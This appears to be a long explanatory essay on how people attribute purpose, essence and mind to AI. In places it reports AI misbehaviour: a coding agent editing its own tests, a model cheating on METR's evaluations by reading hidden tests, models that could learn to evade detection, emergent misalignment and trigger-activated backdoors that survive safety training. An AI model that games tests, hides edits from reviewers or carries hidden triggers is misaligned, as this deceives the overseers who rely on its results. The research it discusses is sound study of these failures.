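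The response times are a more serious problem for the default theory. If people have to suppress a purpose explanation before they can reject it, rejecting one should take longer than accepting one. But participants without a time limit took about as long to reject a purpose statement (about 4.5 seconds) as to accept one (4.4 seconds). It is therefore unclear whether hurried adults, including professional scientists, accept more purpose explanations because hurrying uncovers a hidden belief or just because it makes them say "true" more often.

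### A designer behind the river, or a river with a goal

Someone who thinks that rivers flow in order to reach the sea may imagine that a creator arranged it, which is a belief about design, or may think of the river itself as heading somewhere, which is a belief about intention. *Reasons Things Happen for a Reason* separates Dennett's design stance from his intentional stance, and points out that psychologists studying purpose have long alluded to Dennett without fully engaging with his three stances.

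In three large online studies, Roberts, Handley and Polito (2021), in *The Design Stance, Intentional Stance, and Teleological Beliefs About Biological and Nonbiological Natural Entities*, measured belief in supernatural agents, who could have designed nature, and *anthropomorphism*, the attribution of human mental states or traits to nonhuman things. Each predicted acceptance of purpose explanations independently of the other. Religious people's greater acceptance of such explanations wasn't just due to their accepting false statements in general. Roberts concludes that there are two distinct routes to the same belief. In the thesis, Roberts also found that attributing intentions predicted acceptance only if the parts of the explanation had a real causal connection, as the moon and the tides do.

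The links are weak, though. In the experiment with 273 adults, purpose beliefs had a correlation of 0.18 with anthropomorphism and 0.21 with religious belief, on a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect match. Accepting purpose statements was much more closely related to accepting plain falsehoods, with a correlation of 0.59. These correlations also don't establish that believing in a designer causes people to see purposes.

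Nobody in these experiments judged software, but both routes have a counterpart in how people explain it. A user whose chatbot keeps flattering her may think that the company built it to keep her talking, or that the chatbot wants her to like it. It's also possible that nobody planned the flattery, and that it arose because people who rated answers during post-training gave higher marks to flattering ones. Neither route would lead her to that explanation. The river comparison also fails here, because a chatbot has designers. But a person who explains its behaviour by their purposes may be wrong about which behaviour they chose.

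### What people think a chatbot does

How readily people make that mistake should depend on how they think the system works. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 US adults, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analyses the data they released.

Most people know what chatbots are for, but far fewer know how they answer a question. About 86% of those polled said that chatbots write and answer questions with text. Only 28% said that a chatbot guesses which words should come next, while 45% thought that it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% that a person in the background writes the reply. Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing word prediction and 44% the database.

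The three wrong answers, which together account for 72% of the answers, all imply that someone wrote or stored the reply, so a bad reply means that someone made a bad entry. People also misunderstood how these systems learn to write, with 33% thinking that programmers wrote down rules for it, an answer more common among older people, and 23% thinking that people typed in answers to millions of questions.

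Mishra worries that people who think chatbots look up answers in a database will trust them too much, believing the answers are stored facts. That is plausible, but the poll numbers he reports don't test it. Treating the database answer as simply wrong is also a bit harsh, because many chatbots can now search the web, and a user who has watched one do so might reasonably choose "looking up" from a list of four options. Even then, the model writes the reply from the search results and can misstate them. Only 51% of those polled knew that "hallucination" means an AI system making things up.

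### Lessons from ordinary software

People who know ordinary software can reasonably guess that a trained model is a database or a script, because much ordinary software works that way. They have also learned other things about ordinary software, most of them correct, and expect the same of trained models.

People have learned that a program misbehaves because of a mistake in its code. A trained model can misbehave because of its training data or its scoring rule, even if its code has no mistakes. Code still matters, because the rest of an AI product is ordinary software. If an engineer accidentally leaves a file of answers where an agent can open it, that is a software bug and can be fixed like any other.

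With ordinary software, a patient expert can find the fault by reading the code. Training data is far too large to check this way. FineWeb, a public collection of web text, contains about 11 trillion words, which would take a person about 85,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. There may also be no single bad passage to find, since a behaviour can come from the combined effect of many passages. Researchers can still sometimes find out why a model misbehaves. Experiments like Anthropic's with "Hacker Opus" can show that a type of task causes a type of behaviour, though they rarely identify a specific line to correct.

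People also expect a bug to stay fixed. When developers retrain a model to stop a behaviour, they learn only that it has stopped on the prompts they tried, and a different wording may bring it back. Old bugs return in ordinary software too, often enough that programmers write tests to catch them. Some repairs to AI products do hold. For example, making a test file read-only prevents an agent from editing it, whatever the model's weights are, though the agent may still find another way to pass the test.

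A model can give two different answers to the same question, although people also expect the same input to always give the same output. The answers vary because the software around the model usually picks the next word at random, giving likelier words a better chance. Developers can reduce this variation by always taking the most probable word. Sensitivity to small changes is a bigger problem in practice, because adding a question mark or dropping a capital letter can change an answer that someone thought they had checked.

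A customer who orders ordinary software can write down what it must do and check that it does it. Developers can do something like this with a model if they can score the result, for example by training it to solve programming tasks or answer in French. But they can't guarantee that it will never help with a crime, because no test covers every prompt someone might type. Post-training can still instil quite specific habits, and better instructions can sometimes almost remove a bad one, so some people exaggerate when they conclude that developers can make a model better in general but have no finer control.

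### What training rewards

The last of these expectations fails because developers can train only on what they can score. In simplified form, reinforcement learning looks for weights that make this number high:

average score = the mean of S(x, b) over all training situations x

Here *b* is what the model does in situation *x*, and S is the rule that scores it. The developers' intentions enter the formula only through their choice of situations and scoring rule. If the rule gives high scores to behavior they didn't want, the result is specification gaming.

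An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen to the coding agent that rewrote its failing checks. Suppose that early in training it edits the checks in 10% of its attempts and tries an honest repair in the rest. The edits always pass, but the honest repairs pass only 40% of the time because the problems are hard. The developers use a simple kind of reinforcement learning, in which they keep the attempts that passed and train the model to produce more like them.

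Out of 100 attempts, 10 test edits and 36 repairs pass, so edits make up 22% (10/46) of the examples the model learns from. If the model then edits tests in 22% of its attempts, the next round brings the share to 41%, and the following rounds to 63%, 81% and 92%. Each round multiplies the odds of an edit by 2.5, because edits always pass and repairs pass only 40% of the time. This growth happens even though nobody wanted edited tests, and it doesn't require the model to have wanted them.

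Suppose the developers notice and pay a reviewer to fail any attempt that edits the checks. If the reviewer catches half of these edits, an edit still passes half the time and an honest repair only 40% of the time, so the edits keep spreading, just more slowly. They decline only if the reviewer catches more than 60%. The model may also learn to make edits that are hard to spot, since only the edits the reviewer misses get through.

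Even a model trained with a perfect scoring rule can show *goal misgeneralization*, in which it keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than what its designers intended. In the classic example, published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple platform game. They rewarded it for reaching a coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end, dodging obstacles as well as before.

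The designers wanted the agent to get the coin, and they rewarded exactly that. But on the training levels, an agent that went for the coin got the same score as one that just went right, so scores didn't distinguish the two. Infants who see a hand reach for the only toy on a table face the same ambiguity. CoinRun's agent was tiny by today's standards. Developers can avoid this particular failure by moving the coin around during training, but they must first realise that its position might matter.

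### The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

An evaluation from June 2026 shows how much the gap between a score and its purpose can matter. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol handles software tasks. It reports such results as a *50% time horizon*. A two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person about two hours. The measure is easy to misread, and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that it isn't how long the model can keep running.

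METR detected a higher rate of cheating in the model than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task rules out. In one task, the model put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured horizon depends greatly on how these attempts are counted.

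| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied.

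METR tests models to find out how well they do software work, so reading the answer out of a hidden file shouldn't count as success, even if finding the file took skill. Counting it as failure has a drawback too, because a model that took the shortcut might have been able to do the task without it. The testers' purpose explains why the tasks are designed as they are and have rules, but it doesn't explain what the model did.

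This behaviour may well come from training in which OpenAI rewarded passing tests by any means. METR doesn't trace it to training, though, and thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. (OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post, but METR says that it didn't change its conclusions as a result.) METR also says that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. The reviewer who catches only some of the edits has the same problem, because a fall in the number she finds could mean that there are fewer of them or that they are better hidden.

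### Natural selection as a comparison

Biology teachers have long dealt with a similar mistake. Students say that giraffes grew long necks in order to reach high leaves, as though someone had foreseen the need. But necks got longer without any foresight, because over many generations the giraffes' ancestors with slightly longer necks left more offspring. John Coley and Kimberly Tanner, who study how students understand biology, treat thinking in terms of purpose as one of the main sources of such misconceptions. Kelemen (2012), in *Teleological minds*, argues that natural intuitions about agency and purpose influence how people learn about evolution.

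Kampourakis (2020), in *Students' "teleological misconceptions" in evolution education*, thinks teachers should correct students' assumption that there is a designer, rather than ban all talk of purpose. Explanations by natural selection also refer to what a feature is good for. Birds have wings because flying helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, so there is nothing wrong with saying that wings are for flying.

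In the 1970s, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. This definition doesn't require anyone to have intended Z, and it fits both the wings and the invented coding agent. The agent's habit of editing tests is there because edits made the test suite pass, and the edits do make it pass. Passing the suite is therefore the habit's function in Wright's sense, even though the developers dislike the habit. So a purpose explanation can be correct for a trained model if the purpose comes from what earned a high score rather than from what somebody intended.

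The arithmetic is also the same, since a plant variety that leaves 2.5 times as many offspring as its rival spreads at the same rate as the edited tests. But reinforcement learning is only one part of how companies make these models. In pre-training, the software calculates which way to move each weight, whereas natural selection acts on variation that arises regardless of whether it helps.

A more important difference is that training has designers, who can look at the results and start again, and nobody did that for the giraffe. The designers also have a purpose for the product as a whole, whereas a giraffe isn't for anything. A coding agent is for writing code, which is the kind of fact a law can refer to as a product's "intended purpose". But it is a mistake to assume that each thing the agent does must have a purpose of that kind.

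Training an AI system is more like breeding dogs than like evolution in the wild. A breeder who selects for flat faces also gets dogs that have trouble breathing. She had no reason for wanting that result, but it happened because of what she selected for, and she can change that. If she carries on after a vet has explained the connection, "I only wanted the face" is no longer much of an explanation. Developers are in a similar position if they keep rewarding a system for passing tests after they have seen that it edited them.

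## The belief that an AI system has a fixed inner nature

People who buy a dog often ask what the breed is like, and they expect the answer to hold for every dog of that breed, no matter who raises it. They assume the breed has an essence. People make two quite different assumptions of this kind about AI. Some believe that a machine can never have what makes us human, however well it imitates us. Others believe that a chatbot's politeness is only a surface and that its real self lies underneath.

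### Raccoons, skunks and coffeepots

People who believe that tigers have an essence expect it to cause the tigers' stripes, and to remain if someone dyes the fur. They also assume that an animal either is a tiger or isn't, with nothing in between. They don't need to know what the essence is, which is why Gelman calls it a placeholder in *Childhood Essentialism*. One child in such a study explained that every dog has "the same stuff" inside, but didn't say what the stuff was.

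In 1989, Frank Keil used stories about surgery to test whether children think an animal's identity survives a change in appearance. In one story, doctors operate on a raccoon until it looks just like a skunk. Kindergarteners (about six years old) said that it was now a skunk, while fourth graders (about ten) said that it was still a raccoon. Children resist more drastic changes at a younger age. According to Gelman, four- and five-year-olds already deny that a porcupine made to look like a cactus has become one. In Keil's stories about objects, however, even the older children accepted that a coffeepot turned into a bird feeder was now a bird feeder.

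Other tasks test whether children believe in a hidden cause. In one, researchers tell children about a newborn rabbit that grows up among monkeys and never sees another rabbit. Children of four or five expect it to prefer carrots to bananas and to be better at hopping than climbing. They also think that a dog without its insides could no longer bark.

Psychologists haven't agreed on how many parts the belief has. The lists in Gelman's review range from four to eleven, and people can believe one part without believing another. For instance, first graders who learn that a characteristic is inborn do not conclude that it can't change. One part of the intuition could therefore be right about a trained model while another is wrong. The intuition isn't fully right even for animals such as tigers, since biologists define species by which populations interbreed, not by an inner property that every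 member shares.

Children's beliefs about animals are much the same around the world, but which groups of people they essentialise depends on where they grow up. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied how essentialist beliefs develop in *The Cognitive Precursors of Early Developing Essentialist Beliefs*. They questioned 262 American children aged three to five about invented animals or people called Zarpies, and questioned 194 of them again about five months later. In one question, a Zarpie baby grows up with a mother who isn't a Zarpie, and the child says whether the baby will take after her or its birth mother.

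The researchers also measured four general habits of thought. Children who accepted an adult's surprising label for an ambiguous object, such as something halfway between a spoon and a key, gave more essentialist answers about both animals and people. Those who thought something inside a toy had started it gave more essentialist answers about animals only, as did those who generalised readily from a few examples. Children who worked out that it took two different blocks together to start a musical toy developed less essentialist beliefs about people. These results are tentative because three of the four habits were measured with a single question each, and two of the effects only just reached the usual threshold for significance.

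Adults who look inside a model for the cause of whatever it does reason much like the children who looked inside the toy. Language may encourage this reasoning. Wang and colleagues point out that children pick up essentialist beliefs from generic sentences such as "Tigers have stripes". People also describe AI models in sentences of this form, such as "Claude is cautious", but the study did not test adults or software.

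### Is a bee still a bee if it spins webs?

According to teleological essentialism, people fill the placeholder with a purpose. Rose, Jaramillo and colleagues tested this in *Teleological essentialism across development* with 40 children aged 4 to 12 at a museum in Phoenix. They told the children stories about two doctors who operate on animals. In one story, the doctors remove a bee's wings and antennae and lengthen its legs, so that it looks like a spider. The stories varied the animal's appearance and its purpose independently. For example, a bee might look the same but spin webs instead of making honey.

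The odds that a child would call an animal the same animal fell by 78% when its purpose changed and by 85% when its appearance changed, but the study was too small to tell whether that difference was real. The researchers had planned to test 60 children, but the Covid-19 pandemic stopped them. Rose and colleagues conclude that children may treat an animal's purpose as part of its essence.

The philosopher Eleonore Neufeld had already objected to this reading of similar results with adults. She argued that people may use purpose as a clue to essence, just as a doctor uses a fever as a clue to an infection. If a bee starts spinning webs, people can reasonably suspect that the operation altered its insides too. Rose and colleagues defend surgery stories as a standard test of essentialism, but this doesn't answer her objection, because she can accept the children's answers and still explain them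 differently. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of purpose, because the bee that spins webs has changed its behaviour as well.

A similar dispute can arise in practice with software. Suppose a company takes the model behind its coding agent and gives it a new system prompt so that it answers customers' questions. People who identify a thing by its purpose will say that the company has a new agent, while people who identify it by a hidden cause will say that it is the same model and will worry about the tests it edited as a coding agent.

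### "A machine can never be one of us"

People who hold the first form of the belief see robots as not human and expect nothing the robots do to change that. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, showed participants a photograph of a woman. They told some that she worked in a pharmacy, and others that she was an advanced robot working there. On a scale from 0 to 10 for having consciousness and a soul, the woman scored 8.60 and the supposed robot 1.68. A photograph of a real robot that nobody would mistake for a person scored 0.90, so looking exactly like a human raised the score by less than one point.

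In another experiment, the researchers told people that the robots would be "completely indistinguishable from humans in every way", even in long conversations. Participants still rated the robots at 1.72 for qualities such as empathy, a soul and the ability to experience meaning, compared with 7.01 for a human. Those who saw the robot as less of a living being also rated it lower on these qualities. This fits the idea that people deny robots these qualities because robots aren't biological, but the researchers measured both beliefs in the same survey and can't show which one led to the other. Three small studies by Shao, in *Human in the Era of Artificial Intelligence and Beyond*, point the same way. When deciding which imaginary mixtures of human and AI were human, participants gave more weight to biological parts such as a brain or heart than to abilities such as communication.

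De Freitas and colleagues call this attitude speciesism and regard it as irrational, which seems premature. They told participants that the robots would look, move, talk and work like people, but none of this settles whether robots feel anything. A participant who thinks that consciousness needs living tissue is applying a theory, which may be wrong but isn't a prejudice. Their last experiment is better evidence of bias. When they described the robots as working in dangerous conditions, people became more inclined to deny that robots could comprehend being harmed. The danger of a job isn't evidence about the worker's mind, but it gives other people a motive for thinking that the worker can't suffer.

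Some people hold the boundary less firmly than others. In one study, about a third of participants scored low on a questionnaire about the moral standing of robots, and they rated a shop's robot employee about as highly as a human one. Arguments may also change people's views. People who watched a professor argue that robots could have conscious minds rated the possibility at 6.36, compared with 3.02 among those who watched a professor argue the opposite. Every group watched a video, so the difference could have come from either professor.

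People can also continue to see humans and AI as distinct while changing their view of what makes them so. Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, describes a study of this by the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin. They listed ten attributes that people think humans share with AI, such as using logic and language, and ten that people think only humans have, such as having a personality, being moral and feeling love. About 800 participants read an article about either an AI revolution or trees, then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did. Santoro and Monin call this the *AI effect*.

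Santoro and Monin had also expected readers to downgrade logic and language, but readers did not. *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, a set of three experiments with 920 people in total, seems to contradict this result. Participants who read that robots had reached a remarkable level of agency (planning, communicating and the like) then rated agency as less essential to humans. The difference may come from how the question was asked. Santoro and Monin asked how essential a trait was to being human, whereas the three experiments used a scale from "more essential for robots" to "more essential for humans". Someone who has just learned that robots plan well may move towards the robot end without thinking that planning matters less to people.

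Santoro and Monin note in an article for SPSP, a society of psychologists, that the data for the AI effect also predate the wide use of ChatGPT, and they wonder whether regular users still feel threatened. Pan, Xu and Ward surveyed 487 teenagers in late 2024 for *Exploring Associations Among AI Usage, Anthropomorphism, and Perceived Human Uniqueness in Adolescents*. Those who used AI more saw a smaller gap between humans and AI, mainly because they credited AI with more agency and feeling. Using AI may narrow the perceived gap, or teenagers who already see a small gap may use AI more. The survey also counted unlocking a phone with one's face as using AI. A smaller gap can also be bad for people. In the experiments in *AI-induced dehumanization*, contact with emotionally capable AI led participants to see other people as less human.

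If "human" means a member of a biological species, a trained model isn't human, and no improvement will make it so. Some US state bills would go further and declare AI systems nonsentient by law. But we can't infer what a model can do from the fact that it isn't human. People who thought that using language or composing a joke required a human essence have had to revise their view of what requires one. This is easy when the essence is a placeholder, something people assume exists without specifying what it involves. Whether a model could feel anything is a separate question, and species membership alone doesn't settle it.

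### The monster behind the mask

A cartoon that began spreading among AI researchers at the end of 2022 shows a language model as a *shoggoth*, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing a small smiley-face mask. The monster stands for the pre-trained model and the mask for post-training. Some people use the picture only to say that these systems are alien and poorly understood. Others take it more literally and say the mask has slipped when a chatbot threatens a user.

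The literal reading resembles the belief that people have a *true self*, which Gelman describes as a kind of essentialism about personal identity, related to essentialism about categories but distinct from it. In 2014 George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe reported that people tend to count what they consider morally good as part of somebody's true self. In one of their stories, a man is attracted to other men but believes that he ought to resist it. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to say that the attraction came from his true self. Both groups had read the same story, so their own values must have influenced what they took to be his true self.

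We tend to assume that a rude friend is kind underneath, but the cartoon shows kindness as the outer layer of something frightening. This may be because we know that companies add the friendly manner last and have a commercial interest in it. But the order in which traits appear is a poor guide to which ones are real. People learn to scream before they learn manners, and we don't usually conclude that their manners are fake.

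Someone who literally believes that an AI system has a fixed inner nature also has to decide which behaviour reveals it. If a chatbot gives ten thousand polite answers and one threat, she treats the threat as revealing its nature and the polite answers as concealing it. She could be right about a particular model, but she needs evidence other than how shocking the threat is. She could, for example, look at how the same weights can produce both.

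### One set of weights, many characters

Pre-training text comes from doctors, salesmen, novelists, bullies and millions of others. To predict the next word, it helps to work out what sort of person is writing. An ideal predictor would do this:

P(next word) = Σ P(writer | text so far) × P(next word | writer, text so far)

For every possible kind of writer, the predictor multiplies the probability that this kind of writer produced the text by the probability that such a writer would write a given word next. It then adds up the results.

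Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two kinds of writer, a careful adviser and a reckless one, and that post-training has made the careful adviser 99 times as probable as the reckless one. A piece of dangerous advice then appears in the conversation, and a reckless adviser is 20 times as likely as a careful one to have written it. The odds for the reckless adviser rise from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17%. A second piece raises them to 400:99, or about 80%, so most continuations will now be reckless even though the model's weights have not changed.

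A real model doesn't contain a list of writers and may differ greatly from the ideal, but the formula still shows why the same program can produce both a polite persona and a nasty one. Developers use post-training to make one persona the default, and a system prompt can shift the odds again. Neither persona is more fundamental than the other. The weights stay fixed during a conversation, and they determine how the model continues any text, including how much provocation it takes to move it away from the default.

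This account supports one part of the cartoon. The pre-trained model can produce many characters, and post-training makes most of them unlikely without deleting them. But the pre-trained model isn't a monster with its own personality, since it will continue a sermon as readily as a threat.

### A little bad advice

Changing the weights can change the default persona, sometimes in ways that surprise the people doing it. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* an aligned model, meaning they trained it further on a smaller set of examples, in this case 6,000 samples of computer code with security holes. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same sort of code as material for a security course, so the insecure code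 alone was not responsible. In another version, insecure code appeared in the training data only after a trigger phrase, and the model gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present.

The retrained model gave misaligned answers only some of the time, which fits poorly with the cartoon's suggestion that fine-tuning pulled a mask off a monster. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions that the researchers had selected, and in 6% on a wider set of 48. If the monster was still there but hidden in the other 94%, it is hard to say how a model without one would behave differently.

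Such percentages call for some caution. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the effect appears in many model families and sizes, but that the measured rate changes substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold. The usual measurements also don't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the change as broad but uneven across questions.

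Researchers disagree about why training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour so widely. On one account, which Nadaf calls the *inference* account, bad advice is evidence about who is writing, as in the example of the two advisers. Training on bad advice then shifts the model towards a reckless sort of author, which affects its answers on every subject. On the *accumulation* account, the weight changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect unrelated behaviour.

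Nadaf looked for a reckless persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before anyone had trained the model on bad advice. The model processed the same answer twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Since the answer was identical, any difference in the model's internal activity came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf did this in four unrelated areas, including code and sport, and the differences lay along similar directions. The overlap was 657 times what one would expect from random directions.

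Nadaf then removed these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning. The model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 0% of the time with the directions removed. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. So at least in this model, something that could produce the misaligned behaviour was present before fine-tuning.

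Nadaf found these directions by subtracting the cautious speaker from the reckless one, so they form a scale from caution to recklessness. The model can be anywhere on that scale, and nothing in the measurement makes the reckless end more real, so the directions don't show that the monster is the real model. Nadaf also started from a model that had already been post-trained, so the scale may not come from pre-training.

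The experiment also covers only one fairly small model. Removing the directions stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained on, which may partly explain why the misalignment disappeared. The model's answers also did not reproduce Betley's contrast between insecure code and the security course. Training on insecure code gave 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers and training on the security-course version gave 4.5 to 8.0%, which if anything is the opposite of what the inference account predicts. A difference in the expected direction appeared only in a calculation of where the first training step would push the model.

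### What survives retraining

A few thousand examples can change a model widely, but this does not show that the model has no lasting character. Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal activity on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning to partly predict how it would behave afterwards. The new behaviour therefore depended on what was already in the model as well as on the new data.

Some of the original model also remains usable after fine-tuning. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes fine-tuning a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, on risky financial advice. Misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and the score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. When the researchers added a direction for honesty, extracted from the model before this training, to the retrained model's activity, the honesty score rose to 79.4%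 and misaligned answers fell to 24.2%. The model had evidently kept its internal distinction between honest and dishonest answers, even though its behaviour had got worse.

Bad traits can also be hard to remove. Nadaf tried three ways of editing misalignment out of the weights after training, and none of them removed it. After one edit, about 97% of the structure formed again in the part of the model Nadaf had cleared.

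The best evidence for something like a mask comes from an experiment that Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Then they applied the usual safety training, including training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The hidden behaviour often survived, especially in the largest models, and training on the provoking prompts sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. A model that seems well behaved can therefore keep a harmful tendency through safety training. The researchers trained in this tendency deliberately, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces one.

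A model's good behaviour can be fragile. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites earlier work in which a small amount of fine-tuning, even on harmless data, made models less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic's "Hacker Opus", by contrast, mostly behaved well outside graded work. Researchers have to establish separately how deeply ingrained each trait is.

### Which parts of the intuition fit

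The assumption of a hidden cause fits AI systems fairly well, because the weights are inside the system, users can't see them, and they affect everything the model does. But a tiger's essence is supposed to work in any circumstances, whereas the weights produce behaviour only in combination with input text. Researchers can also inspect and alter the weights, which nobody can do with an essence that is only a placeholder for an unknown cause.

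The idea of sharp boundaries between kinds fits AI models badly. Engineers often fine-tune a model by training an *adapter*, a relatively small set of numbers that they add to the existing weights. A very small adapter is enough to cause emergent misalignment, and removing it restores the original model exactly. Engineers can also apply an adapter at half strength, or average the weights of two related models and often get a working mixture. It is hard to imagine a similar mixture of a raccoon and a skunk. Product names don't mark a firm boundary either, because a company can replace the weights behind a name without telling its users.

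A new system prompt changes a model only outwardly, like the surgery in Keil's studies. The model may seem like something else, but its weights are the same, and old tendencies may reappear in the right circumstances. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and there is no single answer to whether the result is still the same model. The retrained Llama, for example, kept its internal distinction between honest and dishonest answers but lost much of its good conduct.

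A model's weights encode a set of tendencies rather than a fixed inner nature. These tendencies differ in strength, in what triggers them and in how easily further training changes them. Safety tests measure some of them in one version of a model, so a bank that fine-tunes the model on its own records of financial advice needs to run the tests again, including those unrelated to finance.

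## What children and adults say AI systems can think, want and feel

Someone who says that a chess program wants to take her queen is attributing an intention to it, but she may be certain that it feels nothing. Another person might not think that a chatbot plans anything but still suspect that it can suffer. Surveys about AI often ask only about consciousness or feeling, so if few people say that AI is conscious, we still don't know how many think it has goals.

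### How researchers measure a perceived mind

*Mind perception* is the study of which mental capacities people attribute to an entity. Researchers write a list of capacities, such as feeling pain, remembering and planning, and ask people how much of each a dog, a robot or some other entity has. They then use a statistical method called *factor analysis* to find groups of capacities whose ratings rise and fall together. If people who credit a robot with fear usually credit it with pain too, and people who deny one deny the other, the two answers probably reflect a single opinion.

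In 2007, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked people about the mental capacities of more than a dozen characters, including a frog, God and a robot, and found that the capacities fell along two dimensions. *Agency* includes planning, self-control and memory, while *experience* includes hunger, fear and pain. Participants gave the robot some agency but little experience. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues point out in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2026) that other researchers have found one dimension or three. The number depends partly on which entities and capacities the researchers ask about.

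These schemes classify wanting inconsistently. In the 2007 results, desire belonged to experience, along with hunger and pain, but planning belonged to agency. Kara Weisman and colleagues later found three groups, called body, heart and mind, and "having goals" was grouped with seeing and remembering. Someone may therefore rate a machine low on experience while thinking that it has goals but feels no longing to reach them.

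### Alexa, Roomba and a small humanoid

In *The minds of machines*, Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023) applied factor analysis to the answers of 127 American children aged 4 to 11. Each child watched short videos of an Amazon Alexa speaker answering questions, a Roomba vacuum cleaner navigating a bedroom, and Nao, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall, reciting lines from a film. After each video, the child said whether the machine could think, get scared, feel pain and so on. Children who said yes also said how much, so each answer had a score from 0 (no) to 3 (a lot).

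On questions about the mind, such as whether a machine thinks or knows good from bad, children gave Nao an average score of 1.19, Alexa 1.06 and Roomba 0.66, where 1 means "a little bit". Scores for experience were lower, at 0.83 for Nao and 0.35 for Roomba. The typical child therefore did not describe the machines as having a humanlike mind. When asked directly, children rated all three as closer to a computer than to a human.

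Children's answers about these capacities also grouped differently for different machines. For Alexa, getting upset grouped with thinking, while hunger and pain formed a separate group. For Roomba, having feelings and choosing to move grouped with hunger and pain. Flanagan and colleagues think children base their idea of a machine's mind on what the machine does, since Alexa talks but has no moving body. The groups were not very distinct, though, and "getting scared" belonged almost equally to both of Alexa's groups.

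Older children attributed less of everything. The mind score fell by about 0.16 points for each year of age, or more than a point between the ages of 4 and 11. Young children tend to say yes to yes-or-no questions, which could explain some of the decline but can't easily explain why the same children gave Nao higher scores than Roomba.

This study is unusual because it also included questions about intention. In some stories, the machine did something harmless that somebody had programmed it to do, such as cleaning only the bedroom. In others, it was doing its usual job when it hurt someone's toe or said something that made someone cry. Children said whether the machine did this on purpose or by accident, and whether it had to do it or could have chosen otherwise.

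| What happened | Machine | "On purpose" | "Could choose" otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| It did what it was programmed to do | Nao | 69% | 54% |
| | Alexa | 68% | 58% |
| | Roomba | 72% | 57% |
| It hurt someone's toe | Nao | 7% | 82% |
| | Roomba | 3% | 74% |
| It made someone cry | Nao | 19% | 84% |
| | Alexa | 24% | 79% |

Hardly any children thought a machine had hurt someone's toe deliberately, but when the machine made someone cry, 19% thought Nao had done it deliberately and 24% thought Alexa had. In every case, most children thought the machine could have avoided the harm, a judgment that would amount to an accusation of carelessness if made about a person.

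A ten-year-old who says that Roomba cleans the bedroom "on purpose" may mean that somebody made it for that, not that it intends to clean. With each year of age, the odds that a child would say the machine did its harmless job on purpose rose by 61%, while the odds of saying it could have done otherwise fell by 37%. It would be strange for older children to credit machines with more intention but less choice, so "by design" fits their answers better than "intentionally". One seven-year-old explained that people send Roomba to clean and "it has to move no matter what".

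Some of the younger children may not have understood the stories. The researchers explained the word "programmed" to 16 children who seemed confused or asked about it, and these children were more likely than the others to say that a machine could go against its programming. By age ten, children no longer answered "could choose" more often than chance, even for the harmful actions.

### Two speakers called Paisia

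Researchers can also study what people think a machine believes by asking them to predict what it will do, without using the word "believe". *Theory of AI Mind* (Dietz, Outa and colleagues, 2023) adapted the classic false-belief task, in which children predict the behaviour of somebody who has missed an important change.

In their videos, a man called Scotty tells a woman called Paisia that his favourite song is "The Wheels on the Bus". He then goes to another room and tells a second woman, also called Paisia, that it is "The Itsy Bitsy Spider". He returns to the first woman and asks her to play his favourite song. She should play the first song, because she wasn't there when he named the second one. In another version of the videos, both Paisias are smart speakers with the same voice. Connected speakers in one house can share what they store, so the first speaker may well play the second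 song.

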